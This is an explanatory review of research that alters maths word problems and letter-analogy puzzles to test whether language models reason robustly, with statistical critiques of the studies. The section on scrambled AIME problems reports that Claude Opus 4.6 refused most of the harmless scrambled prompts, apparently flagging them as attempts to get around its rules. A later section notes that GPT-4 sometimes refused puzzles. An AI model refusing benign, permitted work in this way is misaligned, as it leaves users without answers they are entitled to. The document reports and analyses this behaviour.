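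## Mathematics problems with changed numbers, conditions and formatting

Researchers can alter a school mathematics problem much as they alter a logic puzzle, by using a program to put in new numbers and calculate the new answer. Researchers concluded from the best-known experiment of this kind that language models copy solution steps from their training data and do not really reason. Others have since questioned whether most of the accuracy gaps behind that conclusion were larger than chance would produce.

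### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) builds on GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. GSM8K is public and very popular, so models may have seen its test questions in training. The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 1,319 test questions and turned each into a template, with variables in place of the names and numbers. Each template included conditions, such as requiring one number to divide another so that the answer is whole.

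A program then generated 50 variants of each question, which gave 50 test sets of 100 questions. The researchers read ten variants of every template, and also any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved examples before every question.

They also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a clause that lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes brings the total to $24, and also adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18.

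GSM-Symbolic also tests models on problems with an added clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
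|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on average on the variants than on the originals. Changing only the names made little difference to accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also conclude more broadly that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

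The results with added clauses only weakly support this, because a problem with more steps is harder for any solver. The researchers point out that accuracy fell faster with each extra clause. Gemma 2 27B did lose 8 points with the first added clause and another 17 with the second, but o1-preview lost none.

For the strongest models, the irrelevant clause had a far larger effect than the other changes. Phi-3-mini dropped 67 points from its original score, and even o1-preview dropped almost 19. Solved examples hardly helped Llama 3 8B, even when all eight were variants of the same question without the extra clause. The examples did help some models that were weaker on ordinary questions, but the researchers do not explain why.

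A clause that is irrelevant to the calculation can still look like an instruction. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins, mentions a plan to donate three loaves and two muffins, and asks how much more the loaves cost. The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming the question's writer mentioned the donation for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from ambiguous wording.

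### Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

The statistical dispute is about whether the spread of scores among the 50 test sets with new names and numbers is a sign of fragile reasoning, as Mirzadeh and colleagues treat it. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But scores on sets of 100 questions vary by chance. If a model had a 79% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or 4.1 points. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1%, with a standard deviation of only 3.0 points.

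The original score is also uncertain, since it comes from one version of each of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared it with the 50 variant scores using a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact, and found a statistically significant difference for nearly all the models they examined.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the comparison involves two datasets, so the test should allow for chance in both scores. They proposed a two-sample z-test, and the differences were no longer significant under it. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues agree that this result follows from the z-test's assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so there should be almost no chance variation.

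This reply shifts the argument from average accuracy to consistency. It is reasonable to expect consistent answers when only the names change. But a model that makes occasional slips will be inconsistent even if it has memorised nothing, so the cause can't be inferred from inconsistency alone.

The z-test also has a weakness, which is that it treats the originals and variants as unrelated questions even though each variant needs the same steps as its original. Comparing each original with its own variants removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty between questions.

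### Allowing for the difficulty of each question

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that makes this comparison. They left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and Phi-3-small because of technical problems.

The 5,000 variants provide less evidence than 5,000 independent questions would, because a model will probably get most variants of a question right if it understands the question and most of them wrong if it doesn't. In the retest, Gemma 2 27B got the original and its 50 variants either all right or all wrong for 56% of the questions. If its answers had been independent, each with an 88% chance of being right, this would have happened for about one question in a thousand.

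A standard formula shows how much information such repetition costs. If *N* items come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as this many independent items:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 5,000 variants would be worth about 196 independent questions.

Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, which they write as Correct ~ Variant + (1 | question). In words, the chance of a correct answer depends on whether the item is a variant, after allowing each question its own level of difficulty. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the model is:

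ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × variant + *u*(question)

"Variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The term *u* is an adjustment for each question and is assumed to be normally distributed. The number of interest is *b*, whose exponential, e^*b*, is an odds ratio. A ratio below 1 means that variants are harder for the language model than their originals. For the small model phi-2, the odds ratio was 0.23. If phi-2 had an 80% chance of solving an original question, its odds would be 4 to 1. Multiplying these by 0.23 gives 0.92 to 1, or a 48% chance of solving a variant.

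To estimate the uncertainty in *b*, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from the set of 100, allowing repeats and keeping all versions of each question together. They fitted the model to this sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. The p-value is twice the share of fits in which *b* had the less common sign.

The choice of test matters. In the retest, the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 69% on the original problems and averaged 61.1% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across the 50 sets of variants. The first two results below can be calculated from these figures.

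| Test | What it allows for | Result for Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test | Chance in the variant scores only | Gap of about 17 standard errors |
| Two-sample z-test | Chance in both scores, but not their shared questions | Gap of 1.7 standard errors, *p* ≈ 0.09 |
| Mixed model | Chance in both scores and shared questions | *p* = 0.024 |

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy (*p* < 0.05). Running 20 tests makes a false alarm more likely, and after Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only phi-2's change remained significant.

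The other models may still have had a gap. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average change was a loss of about 5 points. For many models, the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a moderate loss from none. Phi-3-medium's odds ratio, for instance, could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.13 and 1.56. However, the agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, all the models would tend to score lower on the variants.

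More variants of each question would not make the estimate much more precise, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only 100 questions, each with a single original version. Improving the precision would require templates for more of GSM8K's questions.

The retest also casts doubt on some of the earlier scores. In five cases, Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same average score on the variants for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For example, they list 25.6% for both versions of the first-generation Gemma 7B, although the base model scored 50% on the original problems and the instruction-tuned version scored 33%. Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7% for the base model and 22.8% for the instruction-tuned version on the variants. The base model's gap between original problems and variants was 24.4 points in the earlier study, the largest reported there, but 0.3 points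 in the retest. Other scores differed between the studies by up to 27 points in either direction, perhaps because the researchers used different releases of the models.

### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants also contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose ranges close to the original values, but had to widen them slightly to generate enough variants. They acknowledged that three-digit answers were more common in the variants, but argued that models could handle numbers of this size. They checked the calculations in answers from one version of Gemma 2 9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

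Even a difference this small can add up over several steps. If a solution needs four correct calculations, these rates give accuracies of 95.7% and 93.4%. Arithmetic errors could then account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma 2 9B lost in the original study.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions. The variants had significantly larger ones. The share of numbers below a given size differed between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points. To measure the numerical load of a question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

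*γ* = log *n*₁ + log *n*₂ + …

The kiwi problem has a *γ* of log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, because "five" is spelled out and not counted. Making one number ten times as large adds 1 to *γ*. They then included *γ* in the mixed model, so *b* measured the difference between originals and variants with the same numerical load. The table shows the eight models with a significant gap.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant? |
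|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

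Number size is therefore a confound, and adjusting for it made the gap statistically insignificant in four of the eight models. For gemma-2b, the gap lost significance but shrank only slightly, with the odds ratio moving from 0.42 to 0.49 as the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. The adjustment made the largest difference for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral, but even their odds ratios stayed below 1, so some gap remained.

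### Different reasons for failing

To find out why these eight models lost accuracy, Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solved examples in the prompt. One version only reworded the solutions. Another divided them into sections headed "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Two more replaced them with short Python programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the original problems, then on the variants, for five of the models and the simpler of the two code prompts.

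| Model | Standard prompt | Reworded | With headings | Code | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% / 40% | 45% / 37% | 63% / 46% | 63% / 67% | Weak arithmetic |
| gemma-2b | 19% / 12% | 21% / 11% | 12% / 15% | 14% / 13% | Losing track of what each number refers to |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% / 61% | 67% / 62% | 72% / 71% | 68% / 66% | Learned patterns |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% / 75% | 73% / 69% | 78% / 78% | 75% / 79% | Learned patterns |
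| Llama 3 8B | 55% / 47% | 21% / 17% | 16% / 13% | 48% / 55% | Trouble following a format while solving |

Phi-2 is the clearest case because it had the largest gap of any model, and the gap vanished when a computer did the calculations. Since phi-2 could write correct programs for the variants, it must often have produced the right steps. Arithmetic mistakes are a real weakness, but they aren't evidence that a model copied a memorised solution.

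The other explanations are more speculative. The researchers think headings helped gemma-2b keep track of the quantities in a problem, but its gap closed mainly because its accuracy on the original problems fell to 12%, from 21% with the reworded prompt. They attribute the gaps of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral to learned patterns mostly because they found no other explanation. With headings, gemma-2-9b gained 10 points on the variants, so the standard prompt may have been a poor one for it. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer to the reworded prompts.

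Długosz and colleagues describe these explanations as hypotheses. They tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones. They also did not retest the problems with added or irrelevant clauses, so their results do not affect the finding of large losses from irrelevant clauses. Those losses are much too big to be explained by chance variation in a sample of 100 questions.

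### Conditions that make the old method fail

A model could also have memorised a method rather than an answer. Changing only the numbers would not expose this, because the memorised method still works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore made small changes to problems so that this method fails.

The researchers used 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong backgrounds in mathematics wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version can be solved with the original method, while the hard version needs a different, harder one. Both versions stay close to the original wording but have a new answer. Another annotator checked each problem, and the researchers reviewed every case where o1-mini's answer differed from the official one.

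In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also sit in the middle, which is true of one-third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36.

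Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the problem in ten of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
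| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The 18 models lost between 5 and 32 points on the hard version. The simple version is a control because its text also differs slightly from the original. Most models did about as well on it as on the originals, so unfamiliar wording or numbers cannot explain the much larger loss on the hard version.

MetaMath-13B was an exception. It scored 32.3% on original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7.3% on simple versions of those problems and 5.2% on original problems from the test set. One would expect these scores from a model that had memorised training problems.

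The control does not separate reliance on a memorised method from added difficulty, since the hard problems are harder by design. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two by reading the models' mistakes, concentrating on hard problems where the model had solved the original or simple version. Some of these answers did not account for the changed condition, or used the old technique without checking that it still applied. Others contained ordinary mistakes, such as wrong algebra or missing cases.

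From 20 inspected errors, the researchers estimate that 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from memorised methods. For o1-mini, that would be 24 of its 60 errors on the hard problems, or about 9 of the 16 percentage points it lost. But with a sample of only 20, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. The estimate also depends on the researchers' judgement, since a model can misread a condition without having seen the original problem.

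Repeating the answer to the original problem accounted for less than 10% of errors on the hard version for 15 of the 18 models, and about 15% for the other three, which included o1-mini. A model gave exactly the same response to both problems in only one case.

Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking them the new one. On the simple version, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 58% to 83%, because the model could copy the method. On the hard version, o1-mini's accuracy did not change. The example helped it solve 24 problems it had failed before, but it failed 24 that it had solved before. The researchers attribute these new failures to the misleading example.

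Some of these switches were probably due to chance. Without an example, o1-mini solved another hard problem in 75% of 20 attempts, so two runs on the same problems will not give identical results. Counting the answers that switch between two runs with the same prompt would show how much of the effect comes from the example.

### Scrambled text and refusals

Later tests have used harder problems and newer models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. A simple program can undo each change. One reverses the letters of every word. Another writes the problem into a grid, down one column and up the next. A third alternates the characters of two problems and asks for the answer to only one. The prompt explained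 how to undo every change except one, which only inserted "not not" before some words.

| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of their accuracy on problems far harder than those in GSM8K. Gemini's average combines very different scores on two similar tasks. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the text ran up and down the columns.

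The accuracy losses of the open-weight models Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B are harder to interpret. Unscrambling the text is an auxiliary demand, a skill the original problem did not require. A model that cannot do this will fail however good it is at mathematics. The researchers also cut off responses at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

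Golikov and colleagues removed the need for decoding by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open-weight models were less accurate when other problems came first. The researchers suggest that a model's own earlier reasoning distracts it. In three of these models, the middle and later layers directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. This is consistent with distraction but doesn't prove that distraction caused the errors. If long reasoning does reduce these models' accuracy, decoding could do so even when they recover the problem correctly.

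Claude Opus 4.6 instead lost accuracy because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, but they did not test this.

Refusals can produce a large gap without any loss of mathematical ability, because:

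counted accuracy = share of problems answered × accuracy on those answered

Suppose a model solves 95% of ordinary problems. It answers only 45% of the scrambled ones, but gets 95% of those answers right. If unanswered problems count as wrong, its accuracy on the scrambled problems is about 43%, a drop of 52 points, even though it is just as accurate as before when it answers.

Leaving refusals out would also mislead, because a refusal is still a failure for someone who wanted the answer. The model may refuse the problems it would have found hardest, which would inflate its accuracy on the rest. Reporting the refusal rate and the accuracy on answered problems separately avoids both mistakes. Neither figure would show that Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a spurious feature to solve the original problems.

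### Harmless rewording and model rankings

Small changes can lower accuracy even when the questions need no decoding. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases to alter questions from eight benchmarks, only two of which, GSM8K and MathQA, are about mathematics. A language model classified 99.8% of a sample of the altered questions as keeping all the information needed to answer them.

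Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average loss in accuracy, about 21 points, when the researchers put extra characters around the prompt. Changes to individual words, such as typos, lowered accuracy by an average of up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. These figures are worst cases because they use the most damaging change of each type on each benchmark. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it less robust. Reasoning step by step reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss across three kinds of word changes only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

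A benchmark's ranking of models can change too. Romanou and colleagues ranked six models with public weights before and after each change, and the order differed in 63% of cases. This sounds more dramatic than it often is, because models with similar scores can swap places after a tiny change in accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. For six models it is:

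1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / 210

If two neighbours in the ranking swap places, each moves by one rank, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. When the prompt included solved examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.95 to 0.96, so a typical change was at most one such swap. Without examples, adding quotation marks or new lines around the prompt lowered the correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67, so the order changed substantially.

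Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes a test that replaced some words in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with words that people often confuse with them. Around fifty of each model's answers changed, but accuracy barely changed because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The test compares the scores a model gives to the answer options, so the changes did not come from random variation in generated text.

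## Letter analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A perturbed test can mislead when it requires an extra skill, as scrambled mathematics problems do. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this has happened with a set of letter puzzles. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave the puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 students. In each puzzle, one string of letters changes according to a rule, and the solver must change another string the same way. GPT-3 scored higher than the students on average. Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any training for the task. Critics suspected that GPT-3 depended on familiar sequences from its training data, and tested this by scrambling the alphabet.

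### One puzzle in two alphabets

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, told solvers to use this alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The table shows the same puzzle in both alphabets.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Scrambled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Puzzle | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |
| Answer if the example moves two places | i j k n | t n j a |

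The rule is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it. The same rule applies in the scrambled alphabet, but it gives a different answer because w follows k and q follows r. A solver who fell back on the ordinary order would answer "t n j s" instead of "t n j q".

There are six kinds of puzzle, in which the solver has to extend a sequence, replace the last letter with its successor, replace the first letter with its predecessor, remove a repeated letter, correct a wrong letter or sort the letters.

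### How people and models scored

Hodel and West gave the puzzles to GPT-3 and 121 students. When the alphabet was scrambled and the letters were two places apart, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six kinds. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require producing a new letter. The students' accuracy stayed high. The wider spacing also contributed to GPT-3's drop, since it lowered accuracy on most kinds of puzzle even in the ordinary alphabet.

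In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) scrambled the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made alphabets of symbols. The accuracy of three GPT models fell, most sharply with symbols, while people's accuracy stayed about the same. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

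*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) extended the experiment to harder puzzles. In the hardest ones, the second string differed from the first in three other ways, such as its length or direction. People averaged 26% accuracy on these and GPT-4 about 20%. Scrambling the alphabet made little difference to either, because their accuracy was already low and had little room to fall.

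These puzzles have no single correct answer. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", the rule could be to replace the last letter with "e", which would turn "i j k l" into "i j k e". Lewis and Mitchell counted such answers as wrong, but in a sample of the errors they found that about 39% of people's and 22% of GPT-4's followed a valid alternative rule. If these shares held for all errors, accepting such answers would raise people's score to about 85% and GPT-4's to about 57%. The gap would narrow only from 30 points to 28.

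Some of the other errors are more direct evidence of reliance on the familiar letter order. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the puzzle, a mistake very few people made. Lewis and Mitchell do not report how often this happened.

### What a human baseline can show

Whether GPT-3 matched human performance depends partly on which people took the test. Lewis and Mitchell's paid online participants did better on the simplest original puzzles than Webb and colleagues' students had. The GPT models generally scored below the online participants even in the ordinary alphabet.

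Hodel and West think human scores should serve only to check that the altered puzzles are not much harder than the originals. They argue that scoring lower than people does not prove that a model cannot reason. Children would probably score lower than adults, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tested children aged seven to nine on five puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then on equivalent puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols.

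| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek alphabet | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the ordinary alphabet and much worse with symbols. The children made many mistakes, but no more in the unfamiliar alphabets than in the familiar one. Tested only on the ordinary alphabet, GPT-4o would have ranked with the adults.

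People and models were not tested under quite the same conditions. The models could write at most ten tokens (short pieces of text), so they had no room to work through a puzzle. Both groups saw the same five combinations of rules in each alphabet, and people may have benefited more from this practice than the models did, although the models could see their own earlier answers.

### Checking that the model has grasped the new rule

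A model may fail an altered puzzle because it ignored the new alphabet, not because it cannot reason about it. To distinguish these causes, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) proposed a "counterfactual comprehension check" in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. The researcher describes the changed rule in the same words as in the main test, then asks a much easier question. Its answer must differ under the changed and usual rules, or a model that ignored the change could still pass.

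One of Wu and colleagues' tasks was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, the solver first adds 7 and 5, which makes one nine with three left over, then writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it is 62. For the comprehension check, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10.

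| GPT-4 | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | 100% | 90% |
| Addition, answering directly | 100% | 23% |
| Addition, step by step | 98% | 39% |
| Addition, step by step, after 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88% |

GPT-4 passed the check 90% of the time, so it usually interpreted the base correctly. Misreading the base in a tenth of the additions would explain only about 10 of the 77 points it lost when answering directly. The older Claude 1.3 passed the base 9 check only 47.5% of the time, so misreading the base could explain much more of its failure.

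Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. But the solved examples closed most of GPT-4's gap without changing the model. GPT-4 could evidently learn to add in base 9 from examples in the prompt, even though it added poorly without them. Base 9 may also be slightly harder for any solver, because more sums need an extra digit.

Lewis and Mitchell used comprehension checks too, asking the models which letter comes just before or after a given one. When the answer involved a moved letter, GPT-4 scored 100% for the next letter and 97% for the previous one, while GPT-3.5 scored 95% and 75%. They concluded that the models generally understood the new alphabets, so a failure to follow the instructions could not explain most of GPT-4's errors.

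Stevenson and colleagues ran a similar check, which also included letters two places away. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on it in all three alphabets, although its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Llama did badly with symbols on both the check and the analogies, so its low score there is weaker evidence about its ability to form analogies. In another check, which tested one rule at a time, all four models had trouble moving backwards or two places forwards with symbols, even though nothing else in the puzzle was difficult.

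### Letting GPT-4 run code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) offered a different explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a solver has to work out letters' positions in the scrambled list, which requires precise counting, and that language models count badly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, and failing at it would be weak evidence about a model's ability to reason by analogy.

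They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. In one puzzle, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the positions, counting from zero:

q a h v = 12, 13, 14, 15

q a h m = 12, 13, 14, 17

The model inferred that the last letter moves forward two places and used code again to find the letter two places after f. The answer is "k w b t". Nobody had told the model to use code or to pay attention to positions.

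GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles when it could not run code. When it could, its accuracy was not significantly different from people's (*p* = 0.92). When the researchers told the version that could run code not to do so, its accuracy was 22.5%, so running code caused the improvement. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step without code helped, but it still did worse than people.

In their own check, Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet. It was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lewis and Mitchell's results, because the two checks measure different skills. Finding the letter after k is easier than noticing that w comes just after k. The checks also used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets. A model can therefore pass or fail a comprehension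 check depending on which easy question the researcher chooses.

### How strong the evidence from code is

The comparison with people used few puzzles. According to Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the same paper, they gave GPT-4 with code 60 puzzles at each spacing, because they had to read its long answers by hand. If GPT-4 refused to answer, they ran the puzzle again until it did. The preprint's error counts give these scores:

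| Kind of puzzle | Solved, one place apart | Solved, two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a sequence | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Successor | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Predecessor | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct a wrong letter | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sort | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

With 60 puzzles, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. GPT-4 with code could therefore be clearly better or worse than people at the wider spacing, where people scored 51.5%. The high *p*-value means the experiment found no difference, which is weaker than showing the two are equal. The published version's results differ somewhat from the preprint's, but its conclusion is the same.

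The pattern across the rows partly supports the counting explanation. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten puzzles that involved extending a sequence by two places. In those nine, it wrongly assumed the distance was one place and did not use code to measure it. It used code in the one it solved.

However, code did not help GPT-4 correct a wrong letter, and GPT-4 still failed most of the sorting puzzles. Of its 50 errors with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. In one example, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", which sorts the letters but also swaps the second and fourth. The intended answer for "h r q a j" is "j r q a h", but swapping the second and fourth letters gives "h a q r j". GPT-4's low scores on these two kinds of puzzle therefore partly reflect how the researchers marked the answers.

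Memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement. The puzzles were public before this version of GPT-4 finished training, but when it used code, it did about as well on new puzzles in a freshly scrambled alphabet.

### Whether code rescues the ability or changes the system

The experiment undermines the claim that GPT-4 had no general ability to form analogies. The code looked up letters, but GPT-4 itself introduced the use of positions, found the rule and applied it. GPT-4 still failed without code, so the result does not show that the model alone is any more robust.

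It also leaves open whether GPT-4 can reason only about familiar sequences. Converting letters to positions replaces an unfamiliar order with the counting numbers, which are at least as familiar as the alphabet. If the critics are right, this conversion should raise GPT-4's score. Webb and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 made the conversion by itself. This is a good defence of GPT-4 combined with its code, but the critics had tested the model without code.

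Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting, because a solver needs to know only which letters come before and after b, not that b is the sixth letter. They consider understanding what "next" means in a new alphabet part of the ability the puzzles are supposed to test, whereas Webb and colleagues treat it as preparation for the analogy. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define the task. If recognising that w follows k is part of forming an analogy, GPT-4's failure counts against its ability to do so; otherwise, the failure is a confound.

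Some of Lewis and Mitchell's other results are hard to explain by counting. Their simplest symbol puzzles used alphabets of ten symbols, where counting should be easier than with 26 letters, yet the GPT models did worse on them than on the letter puzzles. The comparison is imperfect because the symbol puzzles covered only two of the six kinds of puzzle.

They also tested digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom-right cell blank. Moving the blank to a random cell lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple example. Counting along a list can't explain this drop, but another auxiliary demand might. Language models write text from left to right, so they would naturally continue from the end of the grid.

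Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, which scored 79%. Lewis and Mitchell left out the puzzles in which digits increase or decrease, so the order of the symbols did not matter. GPT-4 could evidently handle unfamiliar symbols when it did not also have to learn an unfamiliar order.

### Newer models and reasoning effort

Some recent models solve almost all the scrambled puzzles. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 600 puzzles at each spacing, in Hodel and West's alphabet. They do not mention giving the models tools to run code.

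| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Only GLM-5.3 scored below 51.5%, the earlier human result for the wider spacing. That figure comes from Webb and colleagues' 97 participants, who each solved six puzzles, so it is only a rough comparison.

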